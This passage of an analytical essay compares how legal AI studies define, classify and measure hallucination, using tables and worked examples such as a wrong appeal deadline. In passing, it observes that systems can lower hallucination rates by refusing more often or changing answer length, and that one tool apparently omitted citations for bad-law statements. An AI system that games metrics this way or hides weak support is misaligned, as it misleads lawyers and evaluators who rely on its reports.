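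| Faithful summary of an overruled case, presented as current law | Hallucinated (incorrect) | Retrieval error if the labelled passage was missing, reasoning error if it was there |
| Reverses the holding of a retrieved case | Hallucinated (incorrect) | Hallucination |
| Refusal | Incomplete | Any of the three errors, depending on the passages and on how the judge treats refusals |

The schemes agree outright only that the reversed holding is a hallucination, and even there they use the term "reasoning error" differently. Magesh and colleagues would probably list it as the cause of that hallucination. In the decision tree, it is an alternative to hallucination, so no answer can be both. The mistake about Second Life is a reasoning error in one paper and would normally be a hallucination in the other.

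Butler and Butler's definition is stricter about the uncited answer, while Magesh and colleagues' is stricter about the overruled case. Each definition counts errors that the other doesn't, so no fixed adjustment converts one rate into the other. Suppose one system answers 80 of 100 questions perfectly and the other 20 correctly from its training data, with no citations and no support in the retrieved passages. A second system also answers 80 perfectly but gives faithful summaries of overruled cases for the remaining 20. The first system's hallucination rate is 0 percent under Magesh and colleagues' definition and 20 percent under Butler and Butler's. The second system's rates are 20 percent and 0 percent, respectively.

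### What this does to published rates

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17 percent of answers from Lexis+ AI, 17 percent from Ask Practical Law AI and 33 percent from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In March 2026, Butler and Butler reported average rates of 5.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3 percent for GPT-5.2 across their three retrievers. The lower figures do not necessarily show two years of progress.

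But the 2026 rates leave out answers that were wrong and grounded. Butler and Butler's judge marked 53 of Gemini's 300 answers (17.7 percent) and 58 of GPT-5.2's 300 (19.3 percent) as wrong. If all of these contained a false statement, the 2024 definition would give rates at least that high, slightly above the figure for Lexis+ AI. This comparison is rough, because some of the wrong answers may only have left something out and the two sets of questions cover different law. These two sets of hallucination rates therefore can't show whether systems have improved since 2024, though they may well have.

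The choice of definition also affects how the two generators compare. GPT-5.2 hallucinated about twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the computing sense, but it was wrong only slightly more often.

Refusals also distort comparisons. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions. But Lexis+ AI answered 131 accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only 40 accurately because most of its answers were incomplete. A developer can lower this kind of hallucination rate by making the system refuse more often, so the rate means little without the share of accurate answers.

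Changing the definition of hallucination can reverse the ranking of systems on the same answers. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) graded answers to 149 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their broad definition covers any answer with at least one claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't settle, while their strict definition covers only answers with a contradicted claim.

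| Generator, with the E5 retriever | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.3% |

GPT-5 looks much worse than GPT-4 under the broad definition and much better under the strict one, but these figures need some caution. Every contradicted claim counted under the strict definition should also count under the broad one, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet on Luxembourg's civil code, Das and colleagues report 8.3 percent broad and 16.6 percent strict for GPT-5 with a keyword retriever. The two measures must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the text used to check the claims.

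*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) counts mentions of laws and precedents instead of whole answers. An annotator checked each mention against the real source. With no worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 got 236 of 681 mentions wrong, or 34.7 percent. This rate isn't comparable to Westlaw's 33 percent, which is a share of answers. If an essay has ten mentions and one is wrong, the Japanese study counts one error in ten, while a study that grades whole answers counts the entire essay as a hallucination. The Japanese study doesn't count an accurate reference to an irrelevant precedent as a hallucination either, but *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, does. It puts real sources that don't apply, or that the model describes inaccurately, in their own category of hallucination, separate from invented sources.

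### Which definition is better?

The best argument for the legal sense is based on how errors affect the reader. A lawyer can spot an invented case at once by searching for it, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider unsupported citations to real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases. It makes no difference to a lawyer in court whether the retriever or the generator caused the error.

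*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) makes this argument with the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The cited rule exists, concerns the right topic and contains the number 30, so the answer would pass most automatic citation checks. A reader who believed it might give up on day 40, when they still had 20 days to appeal.

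Taranukhin and Shwartz propose testing whether each important claim has a source that exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is current and has the legal status the system gives it. They tried this on 18 short answers they wrote themselves. The trial shows that graders can separate these failures from invented citations, but it doesn't measure how often real systems produce them. They also make a sensible exception for advocacy. A proposed extension of the law isn't a failure, even if it would lose in court, as long as the answer presents it as an argument and discloses the authority against it.

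Grading hallucinations in the legal sense requires lawyers, and the grades can go out of date. An answer that applied the undue burden test to an abortion restriction could have been accurate in May 2022 and a hallucination after *Dobbs* in June, even though the system had not changed.

Developers have good reason to prefer the computing sense. A generator that faithfully reports an overruled case has worked as designed, and calling the result a hallucination suggests that it failed. The relevance of the passages doesn't affect the mark, so two generators given the same bad passages can be compared fairly. The grader also doesn't need to know whether a case is still good law.

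The computing sense also suits tasks where the user supplies the documents. Magesh and colleagues accept that for contract analysis or summaries, faithfulness to the supplied text would matter more than faithfulness to the world. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting legal hallucinations, uses "intrinsic hallucination" for answers that misrepresent authoritative materials given to the model, for example by misstating a holding.

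A hallucination rate meant for lawyers should use the legal sense of the term, and one meant for comparing generators should use the computing sense. Graders who can see the retrieved passages can record both with one or two extra judgements per answer. The difference between the two rates would roughly measure how often a system faithfully reports law that doesn't apply.

### How vendors have used the word

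Vendors have often used "hallucination" in a much narrower sense. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues argue that this can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real legal documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to limit the term to invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false".

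The irrelevant case, the overruled case and the reversed holding in the table above would all pass a test that requires only a working link to a real case. So would an answer that attributes *Luther v. Locke* to a judge who never existed. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free" by that standard.

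A tool can also pass a citation test by omitting bad citations. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeatedly state rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and suppressed any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. That would leave readers without citations for the statements that most need checking.

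The narrow promise has some value, because courts have penalised lawyers over invented cases, and software can check whether a case exists. But "hallucination-free" suggests much more than a working link. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a lawyer who defended a filing by quoting LexisNexis's assurance about its citations and was fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of the blog post that contained the assurance. LLRX found that Thomson Reuters and vLex, another legal research company, had also adopted more cautious wording. It is equally critical of people who still quote the 2024 hallucination rates against current products, which it considers much better than the ones Magesh and colleagues tested.

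## How finely can the errors be divided?

Butler and Butler use "hallucination" to cover an invented precedent, a misread holding and a correct answer with no support. A developer would fix each error differently, and a lawyer would look for each in a different place. Researchers use finer categories to tell these errors apart.

*Parthenon Law* (2026), a framework for building legal agents, illustrates the intended use. It sorts failures into ten classes and pairs each class with the part of the system that should prevent it. Missing numbers, dates and deadlines made up 16.5 percent of the failures when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran in the Codex agent. The proposed remedy includes keeping a running list of figures and dates and checking the answer against it at the end. A lawyer could use the same count to decide what to check first.

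Every extra category needs a definition, enough labelled examples and a rule for borderline cases. *PFME* (2024), a method for detecting and correcting hallucinations in general text, criticised an earlier six-type scheme as subjective, especially its "invented", "subjective" and "unverifiable" types. Legal schemes face the same problem, and their examples cost more because labelling usually requires legal training.

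### Differences from what a judge wrote

Hou and colleagues gave a model the text of a judge's opinion up to a certain paragraph, with an excerpt from each case that paragraph cited, and had the model write the paragraph itself. They sorted the gaps between the model's version and the judge's into ten narrow categories on three branches.

| Branch | Category | What the generated paragraph does |
|---|---|---|
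| Intrinsic gap | Redundancy | Repeats itself without adding anything |
| Intrinsic gap | Citation format | Departs from the standard US citation style |
| Intrinsic gap | Style | Uses language unsuited to a legal opinion |
| Intrinsic gap | Structure | Starts the opinion afresh or ends it too soon |
| Target mismatch | Chain versus parallel | Discusses cases one by one where the judge cited them together for a single point, or the reverse |
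| Target mismatch | Agree versus disagree | Fails to mention that one cited case reversed another, or the reverse |
| Target mismatch | Compound cite | Splits a point that the judge built from several cases, or merges separate points |
| Citation content mismatch | Claim hallucination | Makes a false, irrelevant or unsupported statement about a cited case |
| Citation content mismatch | Retrieval inaccuracy | Relies on an irrelevant excerpt from a cited case |
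| Citation content mismatch | Citation hallucination | Cites a case that doesn't exist or doesn't belong, or omits one it should have cited |

A grader can find an intrinsic gap, such as a repeated sentence, by reading only the new paragraph and the text before it, but must read the cited cases to find a citation content mismatch. Either error makes the paragraph unacceptable, and Hou and colleagues generally count both as hallucinations. A paragraph that repeats a sentence therefore fails just as one that invents a case does, even though a lawyer could fix the repetition by deleting a line.

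The tree treats target mismatches as acceptable, but the "agree versus disagree" category doesn't seem to belong among them. In Hou and colleagues' example, a military appeals court explained that *United States v. Gorski* had essentially reversed the court's own earlier decision in *United States v. Pedrazoli*. The model described *Gorski*, wrote "Similarly", and then reported the opposite conclusion from *Pedrazoli* without mentioning the reversal. The model's paragraph counted as unacceptable only because it also left out a third case. If it had cited that case, it would have been acceptable under the tree, while Magesh and colleagues would treat reliance on a reversed decision as a hallucination.

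A passage can belong to more than one category. One generated paragraph, about a 90-day deadline for replacing a defendant who had died, got five of the ten labels. Its faults included repeating a sentence, ending the case prematurely and discussing an irrelevant part of one decision. The excerpt supplied from another decision was also poorly chosen. The five labels fall into just two categories at the broader level of the tree, intrinsic gap and citation content mismatch. A developer who saw only those two wouldn't know that the choice of excerpt was part of the problem.

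Hou and colleagues nevertheless labelled only the broader level, because hiring enough legal professionals to label all ten categories would have cost too much. They labelled 40 texts, working with a co-author who is a law professor. Their published percentages imply that the 20 texts they used as examples for an automatic detector had 29 labels, only four of them for intrinsic gaps. Spread evenly, those four would provide one example of each kind. At that rate, experts would have to read about 400 texts to find 20 examples of each.

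### Checklists in place of expert labels

*LexAgentHallu* sorts errors into 27 narrow categories, which it calls subclasses, and has 3,414 questions on Chinese law. It tests agents, which take several steps before answering, such as searching for a statute, looking up its exact text and checking that it fits the facts. If 18 agents each answered every question, experts would have had about 61,000 outputs to label.

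Instead, the experts prepared the questions and wrote or verified a reference answer for each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each reference answer into a checklist of the sources, exceptions, deadlines and facts that an answer had to get right. The experts corrected the checklists, and a judge model then used them to grade every agent. Two experts did all this in 170 to 250 hours, or three to four and a half minutes per question. That seems very little time to check an answer against the statutes and review a checklist with up to 19 parts. The method still saves time because the same checklists can grade future agents.

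Nineteen of the subclasses concern the law itself, under four headings: authority, doctrine, procedure and application to the facts. The other eight concern how the agent worked, including its planning, memory and use of tools. The judge model records the steps where each error appears and the step where it began. A developer can then see whether a wrong deadline came from searching with the wrong tool or from misreading a correct result. *AgentHallu* (2026) had already built a benchmark for tracing hallucinations to their source in general-purpose agents, using 693 recorded runs that averaged 7.6 steps.

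Only the authority subclasses have a rule that each error gets one label. For example, citing the wrong paragraph of the right article is a "granularity error" and not also a misapplied source. The other subclasses are less clearly separated. An answer that gives 10 days instead of 15 for a civil appeal has a "period error", but one that gives 30 days instead of 15 for filing a defence has a "procedural-step error". The number of period errors therefore understates how often agents get deadlines wrong.

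Overlapping subclasses also make it harder to interpret the finding that errors cluster. Period errors and appeal errors occurred together 2.82 times as often as they would if independent, which *LexAgentHallu* attributes to a shared underlying fault. But a judge model might give both labels to one wrong appeal deadline. The mix of questions also affects the figure, because procedural errors can arise only where procedure is at issue. If two kinds of error could occur only on the same half of the questions, they would occur together twice as often as expected by chance, even if nothing else linked them.

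More categories also give a judge model more chances to raise a false alarm. If it had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the 27 subclasses in a flawless run, it would find at least one hallucination in 42 percent of such runs. The actual hallucination rates were much higher, from 89 percent for the best configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro in an agent framework called ReAct, to 98.7 percent for the worst. This is partly because the benchmark kept a closed-ended question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts.

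The overall rates are so high that they barely distinguish the agents, but the rates for the process subclasses do. Among runs that ended in a correct answer to an objective question, the share with at least one process error ranged from 7 to 85 percent, depending on the model and the framework. The share with at least one legal error ranged only from 61 to 78 percent, so process errors would be much more useful to a developer choosing between frameworks.

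### Sorting by the kind of claim

Classifying what the answer is about adds detail with less labeling. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, used 510 commercial contracts in which experts had already marked 41 types of clause. They assigned each clause type to one of four categories: numeric (such as a liability cap), temporal (an expiry date), obligation (a non-compete clause) or factual (the choice of governing law). An error takes the category of its clause, so nobody has to assign one.

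Four models extracted the clauses with the whole contract as input, so no retrieval was involved. A judge model then compared the extracted text with the experts' text. The table shows the percentage of correctly located clauses whose extracted content was wrong.

| Model | All | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 |
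| GPT-5.2 | 51.8 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 44.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 |

The overall error rates are too close to help much in choosing a model, but a lawyer can use the categories to decide what to check first, starting with liability caps and obligations and ending with dates. Part of the gap between obligations and dates is probably due to the judge's strictness, because it counted any missing exception as an error and obligations tend to have more exceptions than dates do.

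Even these categories combine clause types with very different error rates. "Obligation" covers 27 of the 41 clause types, and average error rates among those 27 range from 43 percent for termination for convenience to 89 percent for services after termination. That 46-point range is wider than the gap of about 40 points between the best and worst categories.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also measured whether a model tends to leave conditions out or add them. The judge model gave each error exactly one label from a list that includes "missing condition" and "extra condition". From these they calculated a Risk Direction Index:

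RDI = (% of errors labelled extra condition − % labelled missing condition) / 100

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same overall error rate but erred in opposite directions, scoring +0.161 and −0.202. The difference matters to a reviewer, who can catch an invented condition by checking it against the contract. But if the model drops "within 50 miles" from a non-compete clause, nothing in its answer prompts the reviewer to look for the missing condition.

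The index does not capture errors that have no direction, such as a plainly wrong date or the 62 to 71 percent of errors that concerned scope. A score near zero could mean that the model rarely adds or drops conditions, or that it does both often and the two cancel out. Publishing separate percentages for added and dropped conditions would distinguish these cases. No expert checked the judge model's labels, so small differences between models may not mean much.

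Yadav and Gurugubelli then tested whether this kind of diagnosis helps fix errors. They built a pipeline in which one agent challenges an extraction with questions written for its category, such as whether a figure appears word for word in the contract. On 120 contracts, the pipeline reduced the number of clauses invented by Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, from 524 to 287. The number of real clauses with the wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. They didn't run the same pipeline with generic questions, so the experiment can't show that the categories caused the improvement. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether finer categories are worth the extra effort.

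### Categories for explaining a statute

*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* uses categories designed for one task. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1, all since superseded, explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language and gave a practical example for each. The models had the text of the article, so the typology has no category for failed retrieval. Its nine categories are:

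- omission of core elements
- omission of exceptions
- hallucination, meaning invented information or legal consequences
- misinterpretation of a legal term
- oversimplification
- cross-reference failure
- internal contradiction
- irrelevant example
- incorrect example, meaning a relevant example with the wrong legal conclusion

Two law students labelled each of the 480 outputs independently, with fairly good agreement, and resolved their disagreements in a group session. "Incorrect example" was the most common label, with 110 of the 594 errors. A general-purpose scheme might have filed these under reasoning, and developers would then not have seen that models often began to make errors when they moved from paraphrasing a rule to applying it.

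An output could have several labels, and some of the categories overlap. A missing exception, for example, could count as "omission of exceptions" or as "oversimplification", which means losing a critical legal nuance. The students never used the label "cross-reference failure", which is for outputs that fail to include information from another article that the text refers to. Either the models never made that mistake in 480 attempts, or the students recorded it as some kind of omission.

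### One wrong deadline under three schemes

The deadline example from Taranukhin and Shwartz shows how much an error's label depends on the scheme. The system gave a 30-day deadline for an appeal in a case against a federal agency, but the subparagraph after the one it cited allows 60 days.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What a reader of the labels learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Citation content mismatch; on the narrower level, claim hallucination | The citation doesn't support the statement |
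| *LexAgentHallu* | Period error, exception omission and citation–content misapplication | The deadline is wrong, an exception is missing and the cited rule doesn't apply |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | Omission of exceptions | An exception is missing |

*LexAgentHallu* was built for Chinese law, but its definitions fit this case, give the most information, and can separate two possible causes. If the agent found the whole rule but read only the first subparagraph, the judge model should add "observation misuse" and trace the error to that step. If the agent never looked up the rule, the label should be "tool-call error". The disadvantage is that a single mistake counts as three or four errors.

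If the answer had been 20 days, which appears in neither subparagraph, *LexAgentHallu* would still class it as a period error. The Vietnamese typology has no category for a wrong number, so a grader would probably choose hallucination. The two wrong answers would then appear in different columns of the Vietnamese study's results but in the same column of *LexAgentHallu*'s.

Yadav and Gurugubelli's scheme covers only contracts, but a similar problem arises there. A clause might give customers 30 days to bring a claim, or 60 if the customer is a public body, and a model might report only the 30 days. The clause would count as numeric because their definition of a liability cap includes time limits on claims. The judge model could label the error "temporal" or "missing condition", but only "missing condition" would affect the Risk Direction Index.

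*Parthenon Law* makes such choices with software that searches the judge model's explanation for keywords in a fixed order, starting with numbers and dates, and assigns the first class that matches. This takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same explanation. However, a note that the answer "missed the 60-day exception for federal agencies" would probably be classed under numbers and dates, so failures to apply a legal rule would be undercounted.

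### Severity

None of these schemes records how much harm an error could do. *LexAgentHallu* calls one of its measures a severity score, but it is the share of subclasses that a run triggers. The 30-day answer would trigger at least three, while an answer that invented a controlling precedent might trigger only one. Citing the wrong paragraph of the right article also counts as much as inventing the article.

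Error counts can be hard to interpret when they don't include severity. In the Vietnamese study, Claude 3 Opus had the most errors, 196, but also the highest score for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5. Grok-1 had the fewest errors, 89, and scored 4.39. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* concludes that the high accuracy score conceals serious mistakes. But many of the 196 errors may have been minor, and the published counts don't separate minor errors from serious ones.

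*Validate Your Authority* (2026) measures the severity of errors in a narrower task, classifying how a later court treated a precedent. These treatments have a natural order, so they can be placed on a scale from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for a precedent that the court invalidated. The size of an error depends on the distance between the right level and the model's, so mistaking an invalidated precedent for a neutrally cited one is a four-point error.

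Deadlines are harder to put on such a scale. A client who hears "30 days" when the limit is 60 may rush an appeal, or give up too early but still have time to recover if someone catches the mistake. A client who hears "60 days" when the limit is 30 may lose the right to appeal. Both answers are period errors of 30 days. Taranukhin and Shwartz include risk weights in their proposed format for legal benchmarks, which could reflect this difference in harm. As an easier first step, graders could record the stated and correct deadlines next to the label.

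## Should graders mark the whole answer or each claim in it?

The harm an answer can do also depends on how much of it is wrong, which a single label doesn't show. Magesh and colleagues label an answer a hallucination whether one of its twenty statements is false or all of them are. Claim-level grading splits the answer into small statements, checks each one and reports the share that fail. The grader learns more about a long answer this way but can miss how its statements fit together.

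### Splitting the answer

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) describes the software used in the main legal study of this kind. One language model rewrites an answer as triplets of subject, relation and object. "The notice of appeal goes to the district clerk" becomes (notice of appeal, goes to, district clerk). A second model compares each triplet with a reference text and labels the triplet entailed, neutral or contradicted.

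Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting answers helps by running seven checkers over 2,100 answers from seven language models. They checked the answers whole and in pieces of several sizes, and counted an answer as contradicted if any piece was. Checking triplets beat checking whole answers by about 10 points on average on macro-F1, a 100-point accuracy score that gives the three labels equal weight. A checker that reads a long answer all at once can miss an error confined to one phrase. However, the human graders had also labelled the answers triplet by triplet, which probably favoured that method, and the questions were general rather than legal.

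### Two comparisons, ten measures

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares each claim in the system's answer with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. It also splits the reference answer into claims and looks for them in the passages and the system's answer.

Suppose that, in the appeal-deadline case from Taranukhin and Shwartz, the reference answer makes three claims: the ordinary limit is 30 days, the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, and time runs from the entry of judgment. The retriever returns four passages, of which only the subparagraph with the ordinary limit is useful. The system's answer makes four claims: the ordinary limit is 30 days, time runs from the entry of judgment, the notice goes to the district clerk, and the appeals court can waive the limit. The useful passage supports the first three. The fourth is false, and neither the passages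 nor the reference answer supports it.

| Measure | What it reports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the answer's claims that the reference answer entails | 2 of 4 |
| Recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the answer entails | 2 of 3 |
| Claim recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the passages entail | 2 of 3 |
| Context precision | Share of passages that are relevant, meaning that they entail at least one claim in the reference answer | 1 of 4 |
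| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the passages entail | 3 of 4 |
| Context utilisation | Of the reference answer's claims that the passages entail, the share that the answer also entails | 2 of 2 |
| Self-knowledge | Share of the answer's claims that the reference answer entails but no passage does | 0 of 4 |
| Hallucination | Share of the answer's claims that neither the reference answer nor any passage entails | 1 of 4 |
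| Relevant noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that a relevant passage entails but the reference answer doesn't | 1 of 4 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Share of the answer's claims that an irrelevant passage entails but the reference answer doesn't | 0 of 4 |

If the grader counts each claim once, precision, hallucination and the two noise sensitivities add up to 100 percent, and so do faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination.

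Ru and colleagues divide the causes of error into only two groups, retrieval and generation, but most of their measures have a rough counterpart in Butler and Butler's decision tree.

| What happened to a claim | Measure affected | Closest label in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer contains it, but the passages don't | Lower claim recall | Retrieval error |
| The reference answer and the passages contain it, but the system's answer leaves it out | Lower context utilisation | Reasoning error |
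| A relevant passage supports it, but the reference answer doesn't | Higher relevant noise sensitivity | Reasoning error |
| Only an irrelevant passage supports it | Higher irrelevant noise sensitivity | Retrieval error if the search missed the labelled passage, otherwise reasoning error |
| Nothing supports it | Higher hallucination | Hallucination |
| The reference answer supports it, but no passage does | Higher self-knowledge | Hallucination |

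A single answer can affect several of these measures, so the order of the checks no longer matters. If the search fails and the generator then invents a rule, claim recall falls and hallucination rises. The tree would record only the hallucination. RAGChecker doesn't need a labelled passage, because any passage that supports part of the reference answer counts as relevant. The drawback is that nearly every measure now depends on the reference answer.

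Ru and colleagues tested their overall scores against human preferences on 280 pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best rival method and 0.70 between two human annotators. This is decent evidence for the overall scores, although the annotators also saw GPT-4 critiques comparing each answer with the reference answer, which may have biased them towards a method that makes the same comparison. None of the ten subject areas was law. The test also didn't cover the separate measures for the retriever and the generator, which matter most for an error taxonomy.

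### The measures applied to law

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, applied these measures in May 2026 to ClaimRAG-LAW, their dataset of 317 questions. It has 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert with a doctorate checked them.

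In August, in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das and colleagues reanalysed answers from an earlier test of eight systems, without rerunning the systems. They reported two hallucination rates: the share of claims without support and the share of answers containing at least one such claim. The systems combined two retrievers, BM25 (keyword) and E5 (embedding), with four generators, GPT-4o (called GPT-4 in the results), GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since replaced all four generators and both retrievers.

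The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3 percent, for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, to 48.3 percent, for E5 with Llama on the GDPR. The published counts for all eight systems add up to 654 such answers, of which 397, or 61 percent, had exactly one unsupported claim. With BM25 on the civil code, however, most of the affected answers from Llama and Mixtral had two or more. Even GPT-5 with E5 produced one answer with nine.

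The counts don't distinguish between an unsupported minor detail and an unsupported deadline on which the whole answer depends. They do show that most of these failures are confined to a single claim, so a reviewer who could find that claim could often keep the rest of the answer.

For the August paper's second test, an outside legal expert wrote 142 questions by hand, half on each body of law. Das and colleagues ran six of the eight systems on it and report that the rankings were consistent with the first test. Llama did badly again, but the leading system did not keep its lead. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest answer-level rate on the civil code in the first test and tied for the lowest on the GDPR. On the new questions, its rates were 33.8 and 22.5 percent, compared with 8.5 and 4.2 percent for E5 with GPT-4. A developer who relied on the first test alone would probably have chosen the wrong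 system for the second.

Their conclusion that questions from non-experts are especially challenging also seems too strong. The legal expert had marked each of the 317 questions as one that a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert might ask. In 12 of the 16 combinations of system and body of law, the share of answers with an unsupported claim was lower for citizens' questions than for legal experts' questions. The main exceptions were three systems using BM25 on the civil code. With Llama, for example, the share was 80 percent for citizens' questions and 26 percent for experts' questions.

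### Longer answers

If errors are independent and each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, the share of answers of *n* claims with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to four of the systems on the GDPR questions.

| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Affected answers, predicted | Affected answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
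| BM25 with GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| E5 with Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

The two GPT-4 systems had almost the same error rate per claim, but one wrote answers about twice as long, and its answers were about 1.5 times as likely to contain an unsupported claim. The predicted share of answers with an unsupported claim is close for both systems but much too high for Llama, probably because Llama's errors cluster. One mistake can lead to several unsupported claims in the same answer, so the same number of errors affects fewer answers. Variation in length has a similar effect, since a few very long answers can contain many of the errors.

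The comparison between BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with GPT-4 depends heavily on the choice of rate. The GPT-5 system had half the error rate per claim, but both systems had 30 affected answers out of 149. Readers of the GPT-5 system's answers would have met more unsupported claims in total, 51 compared with 33. They would also have received more of what they needed, because those answers covered 78 percent of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 63 percent for the GPT-4 system.

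A developer can lower the claim-level error rate by padding answers with safe statements, and the answer-level error rate by keeping answers short. Neither change would make the advice more reliable. Publishing both rates with the average number of claims and the recall would make these tactics easy to spot.

Length also affects the comparison of commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues point out that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated most often, also wrote the longest answers. Its answers averaged 350 words, excluding refusals, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17 to about 26 percent. Westlaw's rate was 33 percent, so length could account for roughly half the gap. This estimate is rough because the 17 and 33 percent include refusals and the word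 counts don't.

### Questions with a false premise

One question in ClaimRAG-LAW asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. Das and colleagues found that many systems answered as if false premises like this were true.

They conclude that false-premise questions are particularly prone to hallucination, but the first test has only 13 of them. Six of the eight systems had lower hallucination rates on the eight about the GDPR than on general research questions. Six had higher rates on the five about the civil code, and BM25 with Mixtral made an unsupported claim in all five answers. With only five questions, a single answer changes a rate by 20 points, so these results are weak evidence either way.

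The questions written by hand are better evidence. They include 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the published percentages, 31 on the civil code. Across the six systems, about 30 percent of the answers to the false-premise questions had an unsupported claim, compared with 19 percent for general research questions. On the civil code, however, GPT-4 did slightly better on the false-premise questions than on the general ones with either retriever.

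Magesh and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since the commercial tools and GPT-4 they tested were most accurate on the 22 false-premise questions. This is partly because, for these questions only, they counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no sources, which raises accuracy without reducing hallucinations.

The two studies also treat extra detail differently. If a system rejects the premise and then adds a true statement that appears in neither the passages nor the reference answer, Das and colleagues would count a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues would do so only if the statement came with a bad citation. The premises may also have differed in difficulty. In one question, Magesh and colleagues asked about a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. A search would probably find nothing on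 this, which makes the premise easier to reject than an invented duty that resembles the many real ones in the GDPR.

### True statements that count as errors

In the appeal example, the claim about the district clerk is true, useful and supported by the rule, but the reference answer doesn't mention it. RAGChecker calls such a claim incorrect, meaning only that the reference answer doesn't entail it, and counts it towards relevant noise sensitivity.

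This definition greatly affects the legal results. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, relevant noise sensitivity was 47.5 percent and precision only 49.6 percent. Taken literally, half of what the system wrote was wrong. Yet its hallucination rate was 1.5 percent, so nearly everything it wrote had support in the passages or the reference answer. (The published faithfulness score of 90.9 percent is probably a misprint for 96.9, since faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination otherwise add up to only 94.)

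The length of the answers probably accounts for much of that 47.5 percent. Das and colleagues split 63 GDPR reference answers from the dataset into 520 claims, or about 8 each. GPT-5's answers with BM25 retrieval averaged 17.9. Even if an answer of that length repeated all 8 reference claims and added only true statements, its precision would be about 46 percent. The system's actual precision was slightly higher, although it left out about a fifth of the reference claims.

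Das and colleagues instead suggest that noise sensitivity is high because generators misinterpret or overgeneralise relevant passages. But a claim counts towards noise sensitivity only if a passage entails it, and a passage doesn't entail a misreading of itself. Misreadings should mostly raise the hallucination score, just as they mostly count as hallucinations in Butler and Butler's tree.

Some of these claims may still be serious errors. A passage can accurately state a rule for a different kind of case, and a system that applies that rule to the user's question can do a lot of damage. In law, relevant noise sensitivity counts both harmless extra detail and inapplicable authority. At 47.5 percent, the GPT-5 system would have made around 1,300 such claims over the 149 questions. A lawyer could read a random hundred of them and estimate how many were wrong, which would be much more informative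 than the score alone.

Graders can also give true but unnecessary statements their own label. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) split answers about contracts into "legal data points". A judge model tags each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important omission as "missing". Irrelevant points lower the relevance score but not the correctness score. The judge checks the points against the contract, so it can work without a reference answer. This method suits questions about one document better than questions about all the case law on a subject, where no single text is enough to check the answer against.

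### When the strict rate is higher

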